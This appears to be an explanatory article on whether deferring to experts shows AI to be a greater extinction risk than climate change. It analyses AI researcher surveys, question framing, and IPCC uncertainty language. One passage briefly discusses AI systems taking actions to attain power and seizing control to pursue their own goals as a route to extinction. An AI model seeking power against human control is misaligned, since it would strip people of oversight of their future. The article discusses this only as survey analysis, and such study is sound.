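# Deferring to experts when comparing the extinction risks of climate change and AI

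## The argument from expert opinion and the terms it uses

According to the argument from expert opinion, artificial intelligence (AI) is a greater threat to human survival than climate change. Many AI researchers give a sizeable probability that AI will end humanity or leave it permanently powerless. Climate scientists rarely give any probability that warming will do so, and those who comment usually call extinction very unlikely. Someone who trusts each group on its own subject may well conclude that AI is more likely than climate change to kill everyone.

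The best-known figure for AI comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent. No comparable figure exists for climate scientists. *5% chance of AI apocalypse* (2024), a post on a personal blog, therefore compares a number with a verbal answer. It places a news summary of the survey above the MIT Climate Portal's reply of "Almost certainly not" when asked whether climate change will drive humans extinct or destroy civilisation.

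According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned in September 2026 that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher.

### Outcomes, credences and deference

Extinction means the death of every human being. A team that studied whether AI could cause extinction, and described its work in Scientific American, used the word just as strictly. It counted only "a complete wipeout of our species", not the collapse of society. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which people may survive.

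Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) follow this usage and treat futures in which people survive but are locked into a drastically worse condition as existential risks. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of existential catastrophe, though they note that people who quote a p(doom) typically mean the probability of extinction within this century.

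A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily causing extinction. Studies set different thresholds for that share. *Climate change*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of more than 10 percent of the population dying.

These distinctions can greatly change estimates of the risk from climate change. If warming helped push the world back to pre-industrial life and the survivors never rebuilt, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Anyone who thinks such a collapse is possible should therefore give climate change a higher probability of existential catastrophe than of extinction. Comparing that higher probability with someone else's probability of extinction from AI would be misleading.

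A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 5 percent in extinction from AI thinks it has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of a hazard or of the system that produces it, such as a climatologist for warming or a machine-learning researcher for AI. Deference means adopting an expert's credence, or moving one's own towards it, because the expert holds it. A reader who works through a climatologist's reasons and finds them convincing is not deferring, because the same reasons would have convinced the reader no matter who offered them.

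### Why the median and the mean differ

The median of a set of answers is the middle one when they are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose that five researchers give the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent. If the highest answer were 95 percent instead of 65, the mean would rise to 22.2 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

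In the real survey, too, the mean is well above the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares the researchers' answers with those of AI chatbots, and gives the researchers' median as 5 percent and their mean as 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is often higher than the median when most answers lie near the bottom of a scale, because answers can be far above the median but not far below it. Forecasts of dates show the same pattern. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents an older survey whose respondents named the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI able to do most human jobs. They could choose any year up to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

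Whether the median or the mean better represents a field's opinion depends on the purpose. The median is the middle researcher's estimate, and it doesn't show how many colleagues think the risk is much higher. An outsider who trusts every respondent equally would arrive at the mean, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot. If ninety-nine out of a hundred climate scientists put the chance of extinction at zero and one puts it at 10 percent, the median is zero and the mean is 0.1 percent. A fair comparison between the fields has to use the same measure for both.

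Press reports tend to leave out these details. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer of a deeply divided group as something close to a consensus, and omitted disempowerment. The survey's researchers, whom the article quotes, warned against treating experts' predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth".

### The argument, premise by premise

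Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. AI researchers put the probability that AI causes human extinction near 5 percent.
2. Climate scientists put the probability that climate change causes human extinction far lower.
3. Each field is an authority on whether its own hazard could kill everyone.
4. No bias differs between the two fields by enough to reverse the ranking.
5. Outsiders should adopt the views of the experts in each field.

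Conclusion: outsiders should rank AI above climate change as an extinction risk.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Even the premises about what the two groups believe go somewhat beyond the evidence. The AI survey asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so a respondent who answered 5 percent may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment. The evidence on climate experts consists of statements by individuals and institutions, from which a reader has to infer what the field as a whole would answer.

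The premise about authority is stronger than the truism that climatologists know about climate and AI researchers know about AI. Judging whether a hazard could kill everyone requires knowing how hot the planet might get or how capable an AI system might become, and also whether farming, government and remote communities would survive. Someone can be an expert on the hazard without being an expert on whether people would survive it.

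Bias affects the ranking of the two risks only if it is large enough. Suppose that climate scientists, if polled, would put extinction from warming at 1 in 1,000. The AI researchers' median would then be fifty times higher. To make the two equal, biases would have to inflate the AI figure and depress the climate figure by a combined factor of fifty, such as a roughly sevenfold overstatement in one field and a sevenfold understatement in the other. If the climate figure were 1 in 10,000, the combined factor would be five hundred. A bias that multiplied both fields' estimates equally would not change the ranking, even if it made the estimates very inaccurate.

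The last premise requires outsiders to adopt the experts' views outright, and the strong wording matters. Suppose someone begins with a credence of 10 percent in extinction from climate change and 1 percent in extinction from AI, then moves halfway towards the experts, whose credences are practically zero for climate change and 5 percent for AI. This person now has credences of 5 percent for climate change and 3 percent for AI, so climate change still ranks first. Partial deference is enough to put AI first for someone who began with the two risks level, but it may not be for someone who began much more worried about climate change.

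Some critics would refuse to defer at all. The journalist Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a p(doom) rests on no measurement or agreed method, and that when a well-known expert states one, the expert's reputation substitutes for the data that should support it. In Shendruk's view, averaging many such guesses only produces another baseless number. This is a serious objection to the figure of 5 percent. It has less force against the ranking than it may seem to, because throwing out the AI researchers' number removes a reason for ranking AI first but gives no reason to think that the true risk is low, or lower than the risk from climate change.

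### People who rank the risks this way

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known side-by-side estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest single source was unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at about 1 in 10. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. These figures make AI about a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe. They are one person's subjective probabilities, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that he offered them to show only "the right order of magnitude".

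Almost four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four that climate scientists had originally modelled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk lay in the hottest scenarios, and both changes made those less likely. For AI, Ord described some changes that could lower the risk and others that could raise it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, but the largest companies in the world had begun to race one another.

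80,000 Hours reached a similar ranking mainly by looking at physical limits. Its climate profile considers a world that burns all recoverable fossil fuel and then triggers a cloud feedback, for about 13°C of warming in total. It argues that even then, enough land would stay cool and dry enough for humanity to survive. The organisation guesses that the chance of warming severe enough to cause extinction directly is below 1 in 1,000,000. Building on that guess, it supposes that the indirect contribution, chiefly through war between great powers, is at most a few orders of magnitude larger, and settles on something like 1 in 10,000. It also appeals to expert opinion, reporting that most scientists consider it close to impossible for climate change to cause extinction directly. It adds that experts on extinction risk "usually think" nuclear war and certain advances in machine learning or biotechnology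 are likelier than climate change to end humanity.

80,000 Hours moved climate change from its list of most pressing problems to a category called "other pressing problems" in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). One of its reasons was that warming is much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | AI | Climate change |
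|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% (median) | No estimate |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours on AI | Existential catastrophe this century | Plausibly single or double digits, in percent | – |
| 80,000 Hours on climate | Extinction | – | About 1 in 10,000, almost all of it indirect |

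Every row that allows a comparison supports the same ranking, but the rows cover different outcomes and rely on different people's judgement. Neither Ord nor 80,000 Hours reached their ranking by polling AI researchers and climate scientists and deferring to each group, so their rankings agree with the argument's conclusion but are not examples of the argument.

Closer examples appear in online discussion. On a forum for people interested in existential risk, one writer drafted a message for the general public saying that most AI experts consider advanced AI much more likely than climate change to wipe out human life. A reader doubted that most AI researchers believe this. The writer traced the claim to a journalist's article, in which analysts of existential risk, not AI experts, had judged climate change unlikely to cause extinction. In another thread, a commenter thought the AI researchers'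 answers were much higher than a similar sample in any other field would give. The commenter then raised the missing climate side of the comparison by asking whether nearly half of the people who work in green technology would see a 10 percent chance of a billion deaths from climate change.

The forum essay *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* argues that implicit religious narratives colour fears of an AI apocalypse, and that Ord overstates AI's danger relative to climate change as a result. Other readers of Ord think his estimate for climate change is too high. In one discussion, they guessed that the median climate expert would put the risk of extinction far below his 1 in 1,000, and one of them added that Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction.

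### Extinction, expected deaths and total harm

The argument's conclusion concerns extinction only. A hazard can be less likely than another to cause extinction and still have a higher expected death toll, which is the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours cites a model by R. Daniel Bressler that projects 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stops at 2.4°C. Both tolls exceed eight million, though neither is close to extinction. If the chance of extinction from AI were 5 percent, the expected toll would be 400 million, more than either climate projection. But the survey's 5 percent can't be used as the chance of extinction, because part of it covers futures in which people survive.

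Besides killing people, warming displaces them, deepens poverty and destroys ecosystems, at levels far below any that would threaten human survival. A ranking by extinction risk also doesn't settle where money or effort should go. 80,000 Hours also weighs how neglected a problem is and how much progress an extra person could make on it. It gave existing climate funding, about $1.3 trillion a year, as a separate reason for moving climate change down its list.

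## What the 5 percent figure from AI researchers measures

The argument's first premise is that AI researchers put the probability of extinction from AI near 5 percent. The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published answers date from October 2023, so they predate three years of rapid progress in AI. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for more recent figures. Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but they do not seem to have appeared since.

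### Who answered which question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys together. Both surveys invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. For 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 authors and offered to pay them. 2,778 people took part, which the team calculated as a 15 percent response rate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare answers across the years.

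The team wanted to cover many topics without making the questionnaire too long, so it sent most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. Only 1,321 people answered the question behind the best-known figure because the others received a different version. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Because the team assigned versions at random, each group is a fair sample of everyone who took the survey.

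Everyone who finished the survey was asked two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100 percent among five outcomes to show how positive or negative they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". The outcomes ranged from "extremely good", through roughly neutral, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

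The other question came near the end and had three versions. In each, respondents gave the probability that a named cause would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The 100-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

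| Question, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment: general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment: loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment: 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 41% |

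The means were higher than the medians, except perhaps for the version with a median of 10 percent. The mean was 9 percent for the "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2 percent for the general version. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for the 100-year version, though it describes the outcome only as extinction.

### How consistent the answers are

Respondents gave somewhat lower answers to the 100-year version than to the general version, as they should, since a catastrophe within a century can't be more likely than a catastrophe at any time. The median for the loss-of-control version was twice as high, which is harder to reconcile with the other answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

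The difference is probably smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when slightly more than half of a group answers 10 or above. That share was 47 percent for the general version and 51 percent for the loss-of-control version. With groups of these sizes, a gap of four percentage points could be due to chance. The 10 percent median is therefore weak evidence that researchers fear a loss of control more than AI advances in general.

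The same pool of people gave a mean of 9 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2 percent to extinction or similar disempowerment. The first mean should have been at least as high as the second, because "extremely bad" is, if anything, the broader category, and the question about it assumed that very powerful AI would exist. One possible reason it was lower is that respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one. The mean depended heavily on how the team asked, while the median stayed at 5 percent.

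The median for the "extremely bad" outcome has also stayed the same over time, at 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. Over the same period, the year by which respondents collectively saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

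Grace and colleagues cite two other surveys of the field, with mixed results. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. AI researchers thus commonly give disaster a small but real probability, but the median is not always 5 percent.

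The 5 percent figure is not a consensus either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists published individual estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Individual respondents also often saw a chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

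### Why 5 percent is not the probability of extinction

All three versions of the later question combine extinction with disempowerment, so the survey can't show how much of the 5 percent is extinction. Its "extremely bad" question is even broader, because it mentions extinction only as an example.

Grace says the team deliberately chose wording that would count futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people remain alive. But in the AI Impacts account of the survey's weaknesses, Grace concedes that "it isn't clear how much probability participants place on literal extinction". Grace sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents mentioned other kinds of catastrophe in written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. Grace also accepts that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.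 The two outcomes may bring different causes to mind, so a reader who hears only "extinction" may picture events that the respondents were not thinking of.

Answers to another survey question suggest that many respondents doubt one well-known route to extinction, in which an AI system seizes power to pursue its own goals. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. The route still isn't negligible, since many respondents gave the trait a substantial probability. AI could also cause extinction without seizing power, because people could use it to make weapons.

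Each respondent's answer is therefore an upper limit on the probability that person gives to extinction from AI. The comparison with climate change could depend heavily on how far the true figure is below that limit. Suppose again that climate scientists would put extinction from warming at 1 in 1,000. If extinction made up all of the AI researchers' 5 percent, AI would be fifty times as likely as warming to kill everyone, and if it made up a fifth, ten times as likely. The two risks would be equal only if extinction made up a fiftieth.

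A survey could avoid the problem by asking about extinction alone. A forecasting tournament in 2022 did this. Its AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, according to Grace and colleagues, but the group was small and the margin of error ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent. Another option is to keep the broader wording and ask climate scientists how likely warming is to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

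The first premise therefore needs rewording to match the survey. The median researcher who took part gave a 5 percent chance to extinction or comparably severe disempowerment, at any time in the future. That estimate still reflects serious concern about humanity's future, but the argument's conclusion is about extinction, and the share of the 5 percent that applies to extinction is unknown.

### Percentages and odds

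People are poor at expressing very small probabilities, and the form of a question can change their answers enormously. Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the same forecasting tournament, used two versions of a question about the chance of human extinction in a sample of college graduates from the general public. In one version, the median estimate was 5 percent. In the other, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1-in-X". Their median estimate was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

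If AI researchers were equally sensitive to the form of the question, their 5 percent would be a poor measure of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but suggest that expertise in AI and training in mathematics may weaken it.

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, also argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would most naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or much more, and it would be odd if they too meant a tiny chance. Grace knows of only one experiment that has found such a large effect, and even if others confirm it, it would still be unclear which form of the question gives more reliable answers.

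Another reply is that if a few examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give lower numbers, since they are more likely to have come across such examples. But in the survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

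Some of these replies are stronger than others. The point about whole numbers would also apply to the college graduates, who gave the same median of 5 percent, yet their median was minuscule when the question changed. So a percentage question could inflate answers in ways other than rounding, perhaps because 5 seems low on a scale from 0 to 100. The point about long reflection has another possible explanation, since people who already think the risk is high may choose to spend more time on it.

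But 1 in 15 million may not be the graduates' real opinion either. The examples of rare events may have lowered their answers by suggesting that extinction is about as rare as death by lightning. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed to the difference. It does show that a large part of the public has no stable number in mind.

The direct test would be to ask AI researchers both forms of the question. The 2023 survey varied the cause and the time limit, but asked for an ordinary probability every time. Its other questions show that the form of a question does affect AI researchers' answers, though far less. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a date, they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. When they were given a date and asked for a probability, the equivalent answer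 was 34 years. They also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks.

When ranking the two risks, it is important to use the same form for both, as Ord did. If one estimate is a percentage from AI researchers and the other is odds from people who study climate change, such as the 1 in 10,000 from 80,000 Hours, an outsider can't safely treat the whole difference as a difference in belief.

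### What AI researchers say worries them most

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the survey is framed from the perspective of people already concerned with existential risk, and that some questions presuppose high-level machine intelligence. The second complaint applies to the "extremely bad" question, which required respondents to assume such AI. None of the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question required this assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher.

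O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024, the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, placing some answers in two or three.

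Only 3.4 percent of the answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse with 9.9 percent, misinformation with 8.8 percent and the impact on jobs with 7.1 percent. About 87 percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

The figure of 3.4 percent depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team counted "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, as a separate category with 4 percent. It also counted "disempowerment" separately, with 1 percent, but used the word for a loss of human agency or meaning through automation, which can be much milder than what the 2023 survey asked about. Adding all three categories gives at most 8.4 percent, close to the share for misinformation. Other categories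 would also grow if merged with similar ones. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and however the answers are grouped, most AI researchers named something other than the loss of humanity's future.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are. The first criticism bears directly on whether anyone should defer to the 5 percent figure. The second is less convincing, because the answers varied very widely and Grace and colleagues reported that variation prominently.

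UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But the team's question asked for each person's single greatest worry, which doesn't show how worried they are about everything else, so it can't supply the missing probability. The article itself says that the answers were valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risks, not for predicting the future.

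A person can consistently give extinction or disempowerment a 5 percent chance and name a different main worry. Someone who lives by a river might see a 5 percent chance that a flood will one day destroy the house, and still worry most about the leaking roof, because the leak is already doing damage and the owner can do something about it. An AI researcher may likewise regard misinformation as certain and urgent, and a global catastrophe as unlikely, distant and outside their own speciality.

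Both attitudes appear in the sample for the 2023 survey. The team asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Yet the median of 5 percent comes from the same survey. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may attract concern because it would be especially disastrous or is especially likely, and that the answers don't show which.

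The survey summarised a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. On another question, 55 percent said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

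Consistency is a weak test, however. Anyone who ranked their worries by expected deaths would struggle to place misinformation above even a 1 percent chance of extinction, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Perhaps most of the respondents' 5 percent is disempowerment, or they care less about harms far in the future, or many had never considered the number until they took the survey. Only 10.3 percent said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reports that those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, also gave a median of 5 percent. For them, at least, the figure is closer to a first impression than to the result of specialist study.

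## What climate scientists say about extinction and what they decline to say

The argument's second premise is that climate scientists put the probability of extinction from warming far below the AI researchers' 5 percent. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking climate scientists for that probability. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) reviewed the possible causes of extinction and gave experts' estimates where they had any. They cited the 2023 survey of researchers for AI, but for climate change they cited only the philosophers Ord and William MacAskill, who both concluded that the direct risk of extinction appears very low.

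The Independent reported that in a poll by Yale University's Program on Climate Change Communication, 39 percent of Americans thought the chance that climate change leads to human extinction was above 50 percent.

Without a survey of climate scientists, the evidence for the premise consists of remarks by individual scientists, official assessments, and scientists' probability estimates for outcomes less extreme than extinction.

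### Statements by climate scientists

Adam Schlosser, a climate scientist and deputy director of the MIT Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change, says in MIT's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023) that if he "had to rate odds", the chances of extinction are "very low, if not zero". He also considers nuclear war and global pandemics far greater existential risks than climate change.

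This supports the premise, but "very low" could mean 1 in 200 or one in a billion. Schlosser was also more concerned with other harms. Sea-level rise could force island nations to abandon their homelands, which Schlosser calls "an existential threat to them". Such language is common in discussions of climate change, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has used "existential threat" without qualification. These phrases are not estimates of the probability that everyone dies, and a reader who takes them as such will overstate how worried scientists are about extinction.

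Other scientists have refused to dismiss the possibility. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or eventually to human extinction, and called this "a dangerously underexplored topic". The eleven authors included prominent climate and Earth-system scientists, such as Johan Rockström, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and Timothy Lenton. They gave no probability of extinction. Borenstein (2022), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that they wanted scientists to stop ignoring such outcomes, "however unlikely". Their position is compatible with Schlosser's, since a person can think an outcome very improbable and still want more research on it.

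### How the IPCC expresses uncertainty

The IPCC is the UN body for which hundreds of scientists assess published climate research. It completed its latest full assessment, the sixth, in 2023. According to MIT, that assessment names many serious risks, but not human extinction. The IPCC's rules for expressing uncertainty partly determine what this omission means.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50 percent chance. Likelihood is a probability, and authors should normally state one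 only if their confidence is high or very high. Each likelihood term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These terms are too coarse for comparing extinction risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover 1 in a billion, the 1 in 10,000 from 80,000 Hours, Ord's 1 in 1,000, and even 1 in 100, which is only five times lower than the AI researchers' median. Authors with enough information can give a narrower range or a full probability distribution, but for extinction they would need a basis for the numbers.

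The rules also cover cases where authors lack such a basis. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or impossible to measure, authors should not assign a level of confidence. They should instead describe the evidence and agreement, and explain which factors the outcome depends on. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. For example, in the IPCC's 2021 report on physical climate science, Allan, Arias and colleagues' *Summary for Policymakers* calls it "virtually certain" that the upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s. On whether humans have contributed to the loss of Antarctic ice, it reports only "limited evidence, with medium agreement", which doesn't mean the probability is zero.

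However, the rules can't fully explain why the IPCC left extinction out. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to cover improbable outcomes with very large consequences, and to describe them in words when they can't quantify them. The IPCC could have written in its sixth assessment that the evidence on extinction is limited. Kemp and colleagues point to a more basic obstacle, which is that the IPCC summarises peer-reviewed research and had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to assess.

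### What "low-likelihood" means

The sixth assessment discusses "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", and in some cases the label corresponds to a numerical probability. The IPCC considers it very likely that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause between 2 and 5°C of warming. In one example it classes values outside that range as low-likelihood, so their combined probability is at most about 10 percent.

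In other cases the label "low-likelihood" is misleading. The IPCC also applies it to changes in tipping elements, which are parts of the Earth system, such as ice sheets, that may change abruptly or irreversibly once warming passes a threshold. The research digest 10 New Insights in Climate Science points out that scientists don't necessarily know that the probability of these changes is low, only that they can't estimate it well. The digest's examples include a sea-level rise of 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, neither of which the IPCC rules out. The IPCC has high confidence that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable as the world warms.

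Authors sometimes have enough evidence to state a level of confidence but not a likelihood. For example, Time reported that the IPCC has "medium confidence" that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that strongly affects temperatures around the Atlantic, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. Readers can conclude that the finding has moderate support, but not whether the chance of a collapse is 1 percent or 20 percent.

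The IPCC is giving these outcomes more attention in its seventh assessment, now in preparation. The physical science report will have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and "low-likelihood high impact events". In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme held a workshop on the subject in Paris. The draft proceedings, attached to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), describe the likelihood of such outcomes as "poorly known", though they represent the participants' views, not the IPCC's. The chapter may produce better estimates for ice sheets and ocean currents, but it is unlikely to estimate whether humanity would survive the changes, because it concerns the Earth system.

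### The probabilities that climate scientists do give

Climate scientists are willing to give some probabilities. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, asked IPCC authors for numbers that the IPCC doesn't provide. The IPCC models a range of emissions scenarios but doesn't say how probable each one is, partly out of concern that this would understate the uncertainty.

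The team contacted 909 authors between October and December 2022, and 211 completed the survey, a response rate of 23 percent. Each gave a best estimate of the maximum warming by 2100 and the probability that warming would reach 3°C by then. They also estimated when the world would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions and how much carbon dioxide people would be removing from the air in 2050. They then guessed their peers' average answer to each of the four questions. To encourage careful answers, the team let the five most accurate participants each choose a charity to receive $100.

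The median estimate of maximum warming was 2.7°C, and the median probability of reaching 3°C was 50 percent. That median was 60 percent among specialists in climate impacts, 50 percent among physical scientists and 40 percent among specialists in cutting emissions. Weighting the answers to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and working group barely changed the averages.

Two news organisations have also polled IPCC authors. *Nature* approached 233 who had worked on the 2021 report on physical science, and 92 replied. According to Energy Voice, 60 percent expected warming of at least 3°C by 2100, and 88 percent thought the world was in a "climate crisis". Nearly as many expected to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetimes. *The Guardian* contacted 843 senior authors in 2024. Common Dreams reports that 383 replied and that 77 percent predicted at least 2.5°C of warming. One expected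 "a semi-dystopian future" with great suffering in the Global South.

These scientists were willing to make alarming predictions, including some that depend on future politics as well as physics, so a dislike of numbers or bad news doesn't explain any reluctance to discuss extinction. But it would be unfair to say that they declined to answer a question about it. The published results of the three surveys contain no such question, so their silence is partly due to the people who wrote the questions.

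The survey by Wynes and colleagues also gives reasons to be cautious about any extinction figure from a future poll. Respondents' median date for net zero was 2075, which in the IPCC's scenarios fits warming of about 2°C, not the 2.7°C they predicted. The team could not tell whether respondents distrusted the models, imagined different emissions or hadn't connected the two questions. Since their answers were inconsistent on their own subject, their answers about human survival would probably be even less reliable.

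Respondents' guesses about their peers' beliefs also correlated closely with their own beliefs. Those who expected unusually high or low warming wrongly thought they were near the average. One scientist's impression of what the field believes is therefore weak evidence, whether that scientist is relaxed or alarmed.

### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme on the worst outcomes of climate change and asked the IPCC for a special report on them. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had covered the subject. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, to which the median respondent in Wynes and colleagues' survey gave a 50 percent chance. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 25 percent of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They defined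 an "extinction threat" as anything that contributes plausibly and significantly to the total risk of extinction.
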